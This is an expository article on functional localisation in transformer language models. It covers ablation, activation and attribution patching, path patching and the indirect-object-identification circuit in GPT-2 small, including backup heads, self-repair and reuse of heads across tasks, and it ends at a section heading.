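# Functional Localisation in Neural Networks: Do Components Keep Fixed Roles Under Ablation and Patching?

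## How a function is assigned to a part of a network

Functional localisation is the attempt to identify which part of a trained neural network carries out which piece of its behaviour. The approach follows neurology, where a physician who sees a patient lose an ability after damage to one region of the brain concludes that the region serves that ability. In artificial networks, this work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to turn trained networks back into algorithms people can follow. Its findings include claims such as "this unit copies names" or "these layers look up facts". Such findings are useful because knowing which part produces an error shows where to start repairing it.

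In one respect, an artificial network is far easier to study than a brain, because an experimenter can read every internal number, overwrite any of them and rerun the same input with nothing else changed. Researchers therefore routinely find components whose removal damages some behaviour. It is much less clear when such a finding justifies saying that the component is responsible for that behaviour, because a typical experiment uses one family of inputs, one way of removing the component, one score and one trained network. A component's role is the job that researchers say it does in producing a behaviour. The role is stable if it still describes the component when the prompts, tasks, measurement choices or training run change.

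### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer as a stack of layers that all read from and write to one shared record, the residual stream. The model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, the list has 768 entries. The residual stream at each token position starts as this vector, and every layer adds its output to it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next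 token.

Each layer has two blocks. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and uses the results to scale a set of fixed vectors, whose sum it adds to the stream. Each number that comes out of the nonlinear function is the activation of one neuron. The attention block moves information between positions, and it consists of several attention heads that work side by side. At position $i$ a head computes

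$$\text{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad a_i = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK} X^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $x_j$ is the residual-stream vector at position $j$, $X$ stacks the vectors at all positions up to $i$, and $d_k$ is the size of the head's internal vectors. The matrix $W_{QK}$ (query and key) scores how well each position matches the current one, and the softmax turns the scores into weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to 1. This half of the head settles where it reads. The matrix $W_{OV}$ (output and value) settles what the head copies from there into the current position. A description of a head needs both halves: a head whose weights fall on the name "Mary" may raise the logit of "Mary" or lower it, and the weights alone leave that open.

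Since every block only adds to the stream, the final logits are a sum, with a term for each head, each feed-forward block and the original token vector. Multiplying a head's output by the final matrix gives its direct contribution to each logit. This takes little compute, but it leaves out whatever the head does by changing the input of later layers, which for an early head can be its whole effect. Researchers have to intervene on the network to measure these indirect effects.

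A component is any part of the network that an experimenter can intervene on separately, such as an attention head, a neuron, a whole layer, or a direction in activation space (a specific weighted combination of activations). *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) formalises this by treating the model as a graph whose nodes are the components. The experimenter chooses how finely to divide the model, and a finer division takes more computation to study. For example, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a 1,024-token prompt, because each neuron counts once at every token position.

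### A contrast pair and a score

The experimenter also has to pin down the behaviour. The usual device is a contrast pair, two inputs that differ in one relevant respect and call for different answers. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, works with this one:

- Clean prompt: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" (answer: Mary)
- Corrupted prompt: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to" (answer: John)

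The score is the logit difference, which is the model's logit for the right answer minus its logit for a chosen wrong one. Here it is logit(Mary) − logit(John) for both prompts, so a model that solves the task scores above zero on the clean prompt and below zero on the corrupted one.

Comparing the two sentences cancels out whatever they share. Both are in English, have the same grammar and call for a name, so the parts of the network that handle these features act alike on each. A part that raises all names equally also leaves the score unchanged. The comparison therefore isolates what determines which name the network predicts. The result for a single pair still depends partly on the particular names. Nanda notes that GPT-2 small has a fixed bias of about 1 logit towards "John", against a total difference of about 3, and that averaging over pairs in which the names are swapped cancels it.

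Researchers could instead score the probability of the right answer, but probability does not change in proportion to the logit. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference changes by roughly the same amount in both cases.

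### Removing, swapping and comparing

Here $x$ is the clean prompt, $x'$ is the corrupted prompt, and $c(x)$ is the activation of component $c$ on $x$. $\mathrm{LD}(x)$ is the logit difference on $x$, and $\mathrm{LD}(x;\, c \leftarrow v)$ is the logit difference when the experimenter reruns the model on $x$, overwrites the activation of $c$ with $v$, and recomputes all later layers.

Ablation replaces the activation with an uninformative value and measures the damage:

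$$\text{ablation effect} = \mathrm{LD}(x) - \mathrm{LD}(x;\, c \leftarrow v)$$

Zero ablation sets $v = 0$. Mean ablation sets $v$ to the component's average activation over a set of prompts. Resample ablation takes $v$ from a run on another prompt. Measurements show that the choice of baseline changes which components look important. If a component's activation is 10 on the clean prompt and 9 on the corrupted one, and later layers use only the excess over 9, zero ablation gives those layers an excess of −9. No real input produces that value, and the resulting collapse has little to do with the one-unit difference between the two prompts. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) note that published projects use different baselines, and cite the argument that zeros and averages both push a model too far from activations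 that could occur.

Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay out the version that restores a clean activation. The experimenter runs the clean prompt and saves the activations, runs the corrupted prompt, and then runs the corrupted prompt again with one component's activation taken from the clean run. The normalised recovery score is

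$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}(x';\, c \leftarrow c(x)) - \mathrm{LD}(x')}{\mathrm{LD}(x) - \mathrm{LD}(x')}$$

If the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted prompt and 1.5 in the patched run, recovery is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. A recovery of 1 means that the patch fully restored the clean behaviour. Intermediate values can mislead, because a patch that merely removed the model's preference between the two names would bring the logit difference to 0 and recovery to 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive and advise also checking the logits of the individual answers.

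The same operation also runs in the other direction. The experimenter inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run and measures how much of the behaviour disappears:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}(x) - \mathrm{LD}(x;\, c \leftarrow c(x'))}{\mathrm{LD}(x) - \mathrm{LD}(x')}$$

This is resample ablation with the other half of the contrast pair as the source. Researchers call restoring "denoising" and inserting "noising".

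Inserting a corrupted activation tests whether a component's information is necessary for the behaviour. Restoring a clean one tests whether that information is sufficient to bring the behaviour back while the rest of the network runs on the corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither property implies the other, and illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Inserting activations from random words shows that the head and the neuron are both necessary. Restoring clean activations one at a time finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already contains the result of the head's work. Sufficiency in this sense identifies a point through which all the needed information passes,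 not the whole mechanism.

A third kind of test involves no intervention. The activation difference compares a component's average activity on two sets of inputs, $S_1$ and $S_2$:

$$D(c) = \text{mean}_{x \in S_1}\, c(x) \;-\; \text{mean}_{x \in S_2}\, c(x)$$

Contrast localisers select the units whose activity differs most between sets of inputs. This difference shows that a unit's activity correlates with the distinction between the sets, but not that later parts of the network use that activity. Ferrando and colleagues make the same point about probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property off a model's activations. A highly accurate probe shows a correlation, but the model may not use the information.

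Patching every component costs one run of the model per component and per prompt pair. Attribution patching, which Nanda developed during a project at Anthropic, estimates all the effects at once by treating the network as locally linear:

$$\mathrm{LD}(x';\, c \leftarrow c(x)) - \mathrm{LD}(x') \;\approx\; \big(c(x) - c(x')\big) \cdot \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{LD}(x')}{\partial c}$$

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching a component by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient of the score with respect to that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute this estimate for every component. Nanda estimates that, for all the heads of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt, this is about 30,000 times faster than patching each one separately.

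### A toy network in which the tests disagree

Take three components, A, B and C. Each has activation 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. The output $Y$ depends on A and B in one of three ways, and never on C:

- A OR B: $Y = A + B - AB$
- A AND B: $Y = AB$
- A plus B: $Y = A + B$

The table gives the result of each test on A, and the results for B are the same by symmetry. Every entry except the activation difference is a fraction of the gap between the clean and corrupted outputs, which is 1 for OR and AND and 2 for the sum.

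| Test | A OR B | A AND B | A plus B | C (unused) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation difference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero ablation, clean run | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean ablation (A set to 0.5), clean run | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Inserting the corrupted activation | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Restoring the clean activation | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Attribution patching, slope from the clean run | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
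| Attribution patching, slope from the corrupted run | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Inserting or restoring A and B together | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |

In the OR column, both components are at 1 on the clean input. Overwriting A with 0 gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the output does not change, and the same is true of B. An experimenter who ablates one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both destroys the behaviour. On the corrupted input both are at 0, and restoring A alone gives 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which is full recovery. With AND the pattern reverses, and each component is necessary but neither is sufficient. With the sum, each test finds half the effect in each component. With fifty equal contributors instead of two, each would score 0.02, and a search that keeps only large effects would miss them all.

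C has no effect on the output, and every intervention correctly gives 0 for it. However, C's activation difference is as large as those of A and B.

All this has counterparts in real models. Heimersheim and Nanda, who use the OR and AND cases to explain patching, link AND to heads in series, where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR to backup heads that can stand in for each other. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out the gap between the two directions of patching in general. The effect of inserting a corrupted activation equals the effect of restoring the clean one plus an interaction term,

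$$\text{interaction} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)$$

where the first number says whether the component has its clean value and the second whether the rest of the network does. In the toy network, with A as the component and B as the rest, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR, 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for AND and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the sum. A negative interaction hides a component from ablation, and a positive one hides it from restoration.

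How much the direction of patching matters depends heavily on the contrast pair. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of GPT-2 small by each direction of patching and compared the rankings. On the task of predicting which name receives the object, the rank correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, with the unrelated names, it fell to 0.15. They argue that the interaction between a component and the rest of the network can be large only if changing the prompt alters both by a large amount and the later layers respond to the two changes non-additively. Close pairs therefore make the tests agree, but they cannot reveal the role of any component whose activity the pair does not change.

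Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for the three patterns in GPT-2 small. They searched twice for the connections between components that matter on the name task, once by inserting corrupted activations and once by restoring clean ones. They classed a connection as AND if it turned up only in the first search, OR if it turned up only in the second, and additive if it turned up in both. They then removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one AND connection shifted the output about as much as removing two. Removing one OR connection did little, and removing two additive connections did far more than removing one. The OR result is close to circular, because the sorting had already classed connections that ablation misses as OR, but the sorting did not guarantee the AND and additive results. Chen and colleagues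 recommend running both kinds of search, as does *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a paper on localisation in models that undergo further training. Most searches only insert corrupted activations, so they are prone to missing substitutes.

In the table, attribution patching matches true patching exactly because the toy output is linear in A when B is fixed. Real networks are nonlinear, so the two can differ. Suppose the output is the smaller of 1 and 3A. Moving A from 1 to 0 takes the output from 1 to 0, but the curve is flat at A = 1, so attribution patching from the clean run estimates no effect. From the corrupted run, the slope is 3 and the estimate is three times too large. Kramár and colleagues found the flat-curve failure in attention heads whose weights had saturated near 0 or 1. They found a second failure in components whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels their effect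 through later layers, so that a small error in either effect dominates the estimate.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error in attribution patching across fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ran from 7 to 69 per cent of the range of true effects. In GPT-2 small, a head known to detect repeated names ranked seventh by true patching but twenty-seventh by attribution patching. Most of the error arises in the layers after the component, so correcting for nonlinearity at the component itself does not remove it. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error on GPT-2. Nanda proposed attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses for true patching to check,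 but this check cannot recover important components that the estimate has already dropped.

### From a test result to a role

Suppose the tests agree that a head matters on the John and Mary sentences, and a researcher concludes that the head "identifies the recipient". The step from result to role needs three premises:

1. The component matters on this contrast.
2. The contrast isolates the function, so that what the component contributes there is the thing the researcher has named.
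3. The role found there holds elsewhere.

Only interventions support premise 1, as component C shows. A failed intervention does not refute it, as the OR column shows.

Most of the interpretation happens in premise 2. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that deal with which leader it is, but misses components that detect a political leader or the need for a country as the answer, since neither changes. Even a clean result can fit more than one function. Nanda patched the residual stream of GPT-2 small and showed that the decisive information in the John and Mary sentences moves from the second-clause name to the final position around layers 7 and 8. The heads there might carry the signal "this name is a repeat". They might equally carry the name itself, for later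 heads to exclude. Nanda observes that the patching result is the same either way, although the two explanations assign the heads different roles. A component may also only pass on what others have computed. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore starts from the position that importance under activation patching does not establish that the capability resides in the component's own parameters.

Premise 3 is an extrapolation. Heimersheim and Nanda say that patching results describe the model's behaviour only on the distribution of prompts used to obtain them. A role can fail to carry over in four ways.

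A function assigned to a head using one set of prompts can fail to hold on others. If both prompts in a pair begin "When John and Mary", a head that carries "the answer is the second name" produces the same result as one that carries "the answer is Mary". A prompt that begins "When Mary and John" would distinguish the two. Until someone tests such a prompt, "identifies the recipient" is one of several descriptions that fit the results.

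A head's label may not hold across tasks or in ordinary text. A head whose label concerns recipients may also contribute to unrelated behaviours, which would make it polysemantic, meaning that it has several unrelated roles. One check is to measure selectivity, meaning whether the intervention damages the target behaviour more than it damages others. A head can also behave exactly as its label predicts on template sentences, while most of its activity in ordinary text serves some other function.

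The role assigned to a component can also depend on how it is measured. Changing the baseline, the direction of patching or the score may change which components appear important on the same prompts. Zhang and Nanda describe two heads in GPT-2 small that push against the right answer. When the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names, the probability of the original answer on that prompt is 0.0005. No component can lower it noticeably further, so a search that scores probability misses both heads, which a search that scores the logit difference finds.

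The last way a role can stay fixed is across training runs. When the same architecture is trained again from different random starting weights, the role may end up in another head or spread over several. Head numbers don't correspond between the two networks, so researchers have to check whether any component in the new network has the same role. If none does, the role was specific to the original weights.

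## The name-copying heads of GPT-2 small

The John and Mary sentences belong to a task called indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used it in what was then the most detailed attempt to trace a natural behaviour through a language model from input to output. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the recipient, Mary, is named once and the subject, John, twice.

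Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled with random first names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, the logit difference (recipient minus subject) averaged 3.56, and the model gave the recipient a higher logit than the subject on 99.3 per cent of them. These figures compare only the two names. The average probability of the recipient was 49 per cent, and the accuracy of GPT-2 small on the task is 79.7 per cent according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), presumably because the model often gives some other word the highest probability.

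A simple way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that carry out these steps.

### Path patching

Activation patching measures the total effect of changing a head, including effects that pass through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find out which heads feed directly into which. It measures how much one head, the sender, directly affects one receiver. The receiver can be the final state of the residual stream or the query, key or value input of some later heads. The original prompt has the usual two names. The corrupted prompt follows the same template but has three unrelated names, so it has no right answer.

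1. Run the model on both prompts and save every activation.
2. Run the original prompt again. Give the sender its activation from the corrupted prompt and hold every other attention head at its saved original activation. Recompute the feed-forward blocks.
3. Record the receiver's input in this run. No other head was free to respond, so any change in the input comes from the sender, either directly or through feed-forward blocks.
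4. Run the original prompt a last time with nothing frozen, insert the recorded input at the receiver, and measure how far the logit difference falls.

Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 prompt pairs. They started at the end of the network, with the final residual stream as the receiver, and found the heads that write the answer. They then made the inputs of those heads the receivers, found the heads that feed them, and worked back towards the input.

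Each round tests every earlier head separately, so the amount of computation grows quickly with model size. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, cut it by 60 to 93 per cent by first pruning heads that are unlikely to matter. They also caution that the circuit that path patching finds may be neither unique nor minimal, since a different set of heads did better on one of their tasks.

### The seven classes

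The search ended with 26 heads in seven classes. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | Where the head acts and what it reads | Role assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the word after the subject's first mention; reads that mention | Copies information about the subject one position along |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the subject's second mention; reads the first | Signals that the name is a repeat |
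| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second mention; reads the word after the first | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last position; reads the second mention | Turns the name movers away from the subject |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last position; reads the recipient | Raises the logit of the name it reads |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At the last position; reads names | Lowers the logit of the name it reads |
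| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | At the last position; reads various names | Takes over when the name movers are ablated |

The evidence is strongest for the name movers. They put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the recipient, and the more weight they put on a name, the more they raise its logit (correlation above 0.81). Wang and colleagues also tested whether these heads copy names in general. They multiplied the residual stream at a name by the head's $W_{OV}$ matrix and the model's output matrix, then checked whether the name was among the top five tokens. It was in over 95 per cent of cases for all three heads, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. This test bypasses the head's attention, so it supports the second half of the description, which covers what the head does with a name after attending to it.

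The S-inhibition heads took more work. When Wang and colleagues patched all four at once along the path to the name movers' queries, the name movers shifted their attention from the recipient towards the subject. The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the subject's name, or the position of its first mention. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in activations from prompts that changed one and kept the other. The results roughly fit a sum,

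$$\mathrm{LD} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

where $P$ is 1 if the position information is right and −1 if it points to the other name, and $T$ is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. With both inverted, the sum predicts −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16. Position counts for more than twice as much as the name. The heads therefore work mostly by pointing to a place in the sentence, which the label "inhibits John" would not suggest.

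Some parts of the account are less well tested. Wang and colleagues say they left out several checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. They also did not intervene on the feed-forward blocks as part of the circuit, although the model fails at the task when all but the first are ablated.

### How well the circuit passed its tests

Wang and colleagues tested the 26 heads by ablating every other head and measuring the remaining logit difference. They replaced each ablated activation with its average over prompts that had the same template and three unrelated names. The average keeps the grammar and the fact that a name belongs in that place, but loses the information about which name is repeated. Let $F(C)$ be the mean logit difference with only the circuit $C$ intact, and $F(M)$ that of the whole model.

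Faithfulness is the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$ between the model's score and the circuit's. The gap was 0.46, or 13 per cent of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance. Other baselines and metrics give other percentages.

A faithful circuit can still leave out substitutes, since either side of an OR reproduces the behaviour alone. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay in agreement when the experimenter removes the same heads $K$ from both:

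$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

There are too many subsets to try them all. The gap stayed small when Wang and colleagues used random subsets or whole classes of heads. When they built $K$ greedily, adding at each step the head that widened the gap most, the gap reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. By this test the circuit is badly incomplete. The greedy sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them.

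The minimality criterion tests whether the circuit contains unnecessary heads. For every head $v$, there should be some set $K$ such that removing $v$ in addition to $K$ noticeably changes the score. All 26 heads passed, but the threshold was low, since the smallest effects were only about 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

Faithfulness alone is weak evidence that a circuit is complete. A cruder circuit, without the negative and backup heads and some of the weaker duplicate token and induction heads, kept about half of the original 26 heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than that of the full circuit. Removing heads at random showed that it was less complete, although a greedy search found failures of similar size in both circuits.

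### The backup heads

Most classes contain several heads that have similar functions, so Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together to check whether they had missed any others. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent.

They then ran path patching again on the damaged model. Heads that had contributed slightly before were now the main contributors, and head 10.7, which normally pushes against the right answer, now pushed slightly towards it. Wang and colleagues took the eight heads with the largest effects outside the other classes and named them backup name movers. All eight matter after this particular ablation, but they behave differently. Four behave much like name movers, two read and copy both names equally, one prefers the subject, and one reads the subject's second mention and writes against it.

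Wang and colleagues suspected that this behaviour was caused by dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout is not a necessary cause.

McGrath and colleagues compared a layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer with the fall in that logit when they ablated the layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, the fall was usually smaller than the direct contribution. It should have been at least as large, because ablation also changes the input to later layers. When they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed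 more than it had in the intact model. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

They also found that late feed-forward blocks normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, and lower it less when an earlier layer stops promoting that answer. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

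#### Single heads on ordinary text

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one head at a time on ordinary text, for example over a million tokens with the model Pythia-1B. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

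where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and the logit falls by only 0.2 when it is ablated, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many later-layer heads showed self-repair, in several families of models. The repair was rarely complete and varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda found two mechanisms for it.

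The first involves no other component taking over. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length, a step called layer normalisation. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor $S'$ and everything else in the stream counts for more. When the ablated head is in the last layer, the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

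If the logit is 15, the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02 and a head loses a direct effect of 0.5, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the head's lost contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough indication, that normalisation makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average.

The second mechanism is the release of suppression. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net effect is 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A few neurons often accounted for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the top compensating neuron in the last layer made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases tested. The neurons that compensated varied with the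 prompt. For one head of a smaller model, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

Rushing and Nanda also found that the backup heads of GPT-2 small sometimes copy names on more general text with nothing ablated. The heads also copy names when given the residual stream that the name movers read. So they can do the job, but on the original prompts something in the stream indicates that it is already done. Rushing and Nanda take this as support for a tentative idea they call iterative inference, in which each layer improves a running guess and the first capable head does the task. They also note, as evidence against the idea, that heads that do basic work, such as previous token heads, did not seem to have substitutes.

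#### A standing opposition

Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair unlikely to have one clear explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of it does, and that the compensating components do not switch on at all. An ablation gives a single before-and-after comparison, which cannot distinguish a component that switches on from one that always responds in proportion to its input. They therefore changed the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 by degrees. At dose $\lambda = 1$ these heads keep their normal activation, at $\lambda = -1$ they take their activation from the paired prompt with the opposite answer, and $\lambda = 0$ is halfway. At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each later head contributed to the logit difference, and fitted

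$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Seven of the ten later heads responded linearly to the name movers' signal, all with a negative slope $\gamma$, so they contributed more as the signal weakened, with no threshold. A true reserve would have stayed flat until the signal was gone and then risen. The negative name mover 10.7 had the steepest slope. The response of the other negative name mover, 11.10, was curved, but became almost straight once the experimenters also held 10.7 fixed.

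On this account, the apparent rescue is a reduction in an opposing effect. This fits the negative name movers well, and the copy-suppression work on head 10.7 had pointed the same way. But the evidence here covers only ten heads, one task and one model. Ahmad and colleagues' held-out doses lay between the fitted ones, so they confirm a smooth response but do not prove a linear one. Their main experiments, on true-or-false questions in four larger models, found the same pattern in 68 of 81 units. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the response there, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30 per cent. The two figures measure different things, though, because exchanging one natural activation for another need not reduce the norm of the residual stream as removing a head does.

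### What a weak ablation result can support

In the intact model, the three name movers have the largest direct effect on the right answer. A fall of only 5 per cent after ablating them would not show that they do little, because other heads might do the job instead, later components might stop counteracting them, or normalisation might scale up what remains.

Self-repair can also make ablation rank components in the wrong order. Suppose one head has a direct effect of 2 logits and later components make up for 1.8 of it, while another has a direct effect of 0.3 and nothing compensates. Ablation gives the first a score of 0.2 and the second 0.3. McGrath and colleagues suspect that these errors are systematic, because the network is more likely to withstand the loss of a more important component.

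How much this compensation matters depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Rushing and Nanda point out that finding a circuit only requires sorting heads into important and unimportant. Importance varies so much between heads that a highly important one usually still counts as important after losing a good part of its score. Borderline heads may be misclassified, and on a narrow set of prompts the compensation can be almost total, as it was for the name movers.

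The remedy is to use more than one measurement. Path patching to the final residual stream holds later heads fixed so that they cannot compensate, and this is how Wang and colleagues found the name movers. Ablating suspected substitutes together tests for redundancy. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalisation factor and avoiding zero ablation, which distorts that factor most. Even with all of these measurements, a head's contribution remains distinct from what the model would lose without it. The name movers contribute a great deal, but the model loses almost nothing when they are removed.

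### Repeating both names

If the heads find the answer by discarding repeated names, then repeating both names should confuse the model. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that mentioned the recipient again. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the share of prompts on which the model preferred the subject rose from 0.7 to 23 per cent. Mentioning the subject again did no harm. These results fit the rule, but it does not explain why the model still got most of the prompts with a repeated recipient right.

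In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) addressed this gap. Their DoubleIO prompts insert "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, and their TripleIO prompts also add "Mary sat on a bench". They ran the whole model and the original 26-head circuit on 200 prompts of each kind.

| Prompts | Logit difference, whole model | Logit difference, original circuit | Logit difference, circuit with added connections |
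|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

The circuit outperformed the model it was meant to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. The original prompts repeat only the subject, so the circuit includes only the connections that run from the subject's second mention into the duplicate token heads. The test ablates all other connections. On a prompt that repeats both names, the circuit therefore detects John's repetition but not Mary's, which identifies Mary as the answer. They called this S2 Hacking, where S2 is the subject's second mention. In the whole model, the S-inhibition head 8.6 divided its attention about equally between the two repeated names, but in the isolated circuit it strongly favoured the subject.

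Nainani and colleagues then used path patching to search for a new circuit for each kind of prompt and found the same 26 heads. They had to add 10 connections for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO, all from the extra mentions of Mary. The enlarged circuits recovered 77 and 78 per cent of the model's logit difference.

On this evidence the heads keep their roles, but one label has to change. In the original prompts the subject was the only repeated name, so they could not show whether the inhibition heads turn attention away from the subject or from any repeated name. The new prompts favour the second reading, so Nainani and colleagues call them simply inhibition heads. They also found that head 2.2 attends more to whichever name came first, and that the model does better when the recipient comes first. They left largely open how the model chooses between two repeated names. The new prompts closely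 resemble those of Wang and colleagues, so they test the roles only under small changes to the prompt.

### The same heads on a different task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, also studied a second task, Colored Objects, in which a prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 small does poorly on this task, so they used the larger GPT-2 medium, after first finding a similar circuit for the name task in that model.

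One role differs between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the logits of names in general, including the recipient's. The corresponding head in GPT-2 medium, 19.1, attends only to the second mention of the subject and lowers the subject's logit, which helps the model produce the right answer. Head 19.1 had the largest effect of any head on the logit difference.

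Path patching on the colour task then identified many of the same heads. Of the 32 heads in at least one circuit, 25 (78 per cent) were in both. Two random sets the size of these circuits, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two. The duplicate token, induction and mover heads did recognisably the same work in both tasks, except that the movers copied colours instead of names. Merullo and colleagues warn that they have no exact way to measure overlap, and the 78 per cent figure depends on counting the top 2 per cent of heads at each stage.

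The heads that differed between the two tasks are more informative about roles. On colours, three "content gatherer" heads direct the movers' attention towards particular words, whereas on names the inhibition heads direct attention away from certain words. The inhibition heads were still active on colours, but they attended to all the colour words without favouring the wrong ones, and patching them slightly improved the result. Head 19.1 attended mostly to the first token of the prompt, a common sign that a head is idle.

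GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6 per cent of the colour questions correctly. When Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. It was 81.5 per cent when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1 per cent when they changed only head 19.1. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit.

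This is good evidence that the connection from inhibition heads to movers works on colours as well as names. It is weaker evidence about what the model does unaided, because the experimenters supplied the missing information about which colours were wrong. In the untouched model, the inhibition heads do not play this role for colours.

### Swap graphs and smaller circuits

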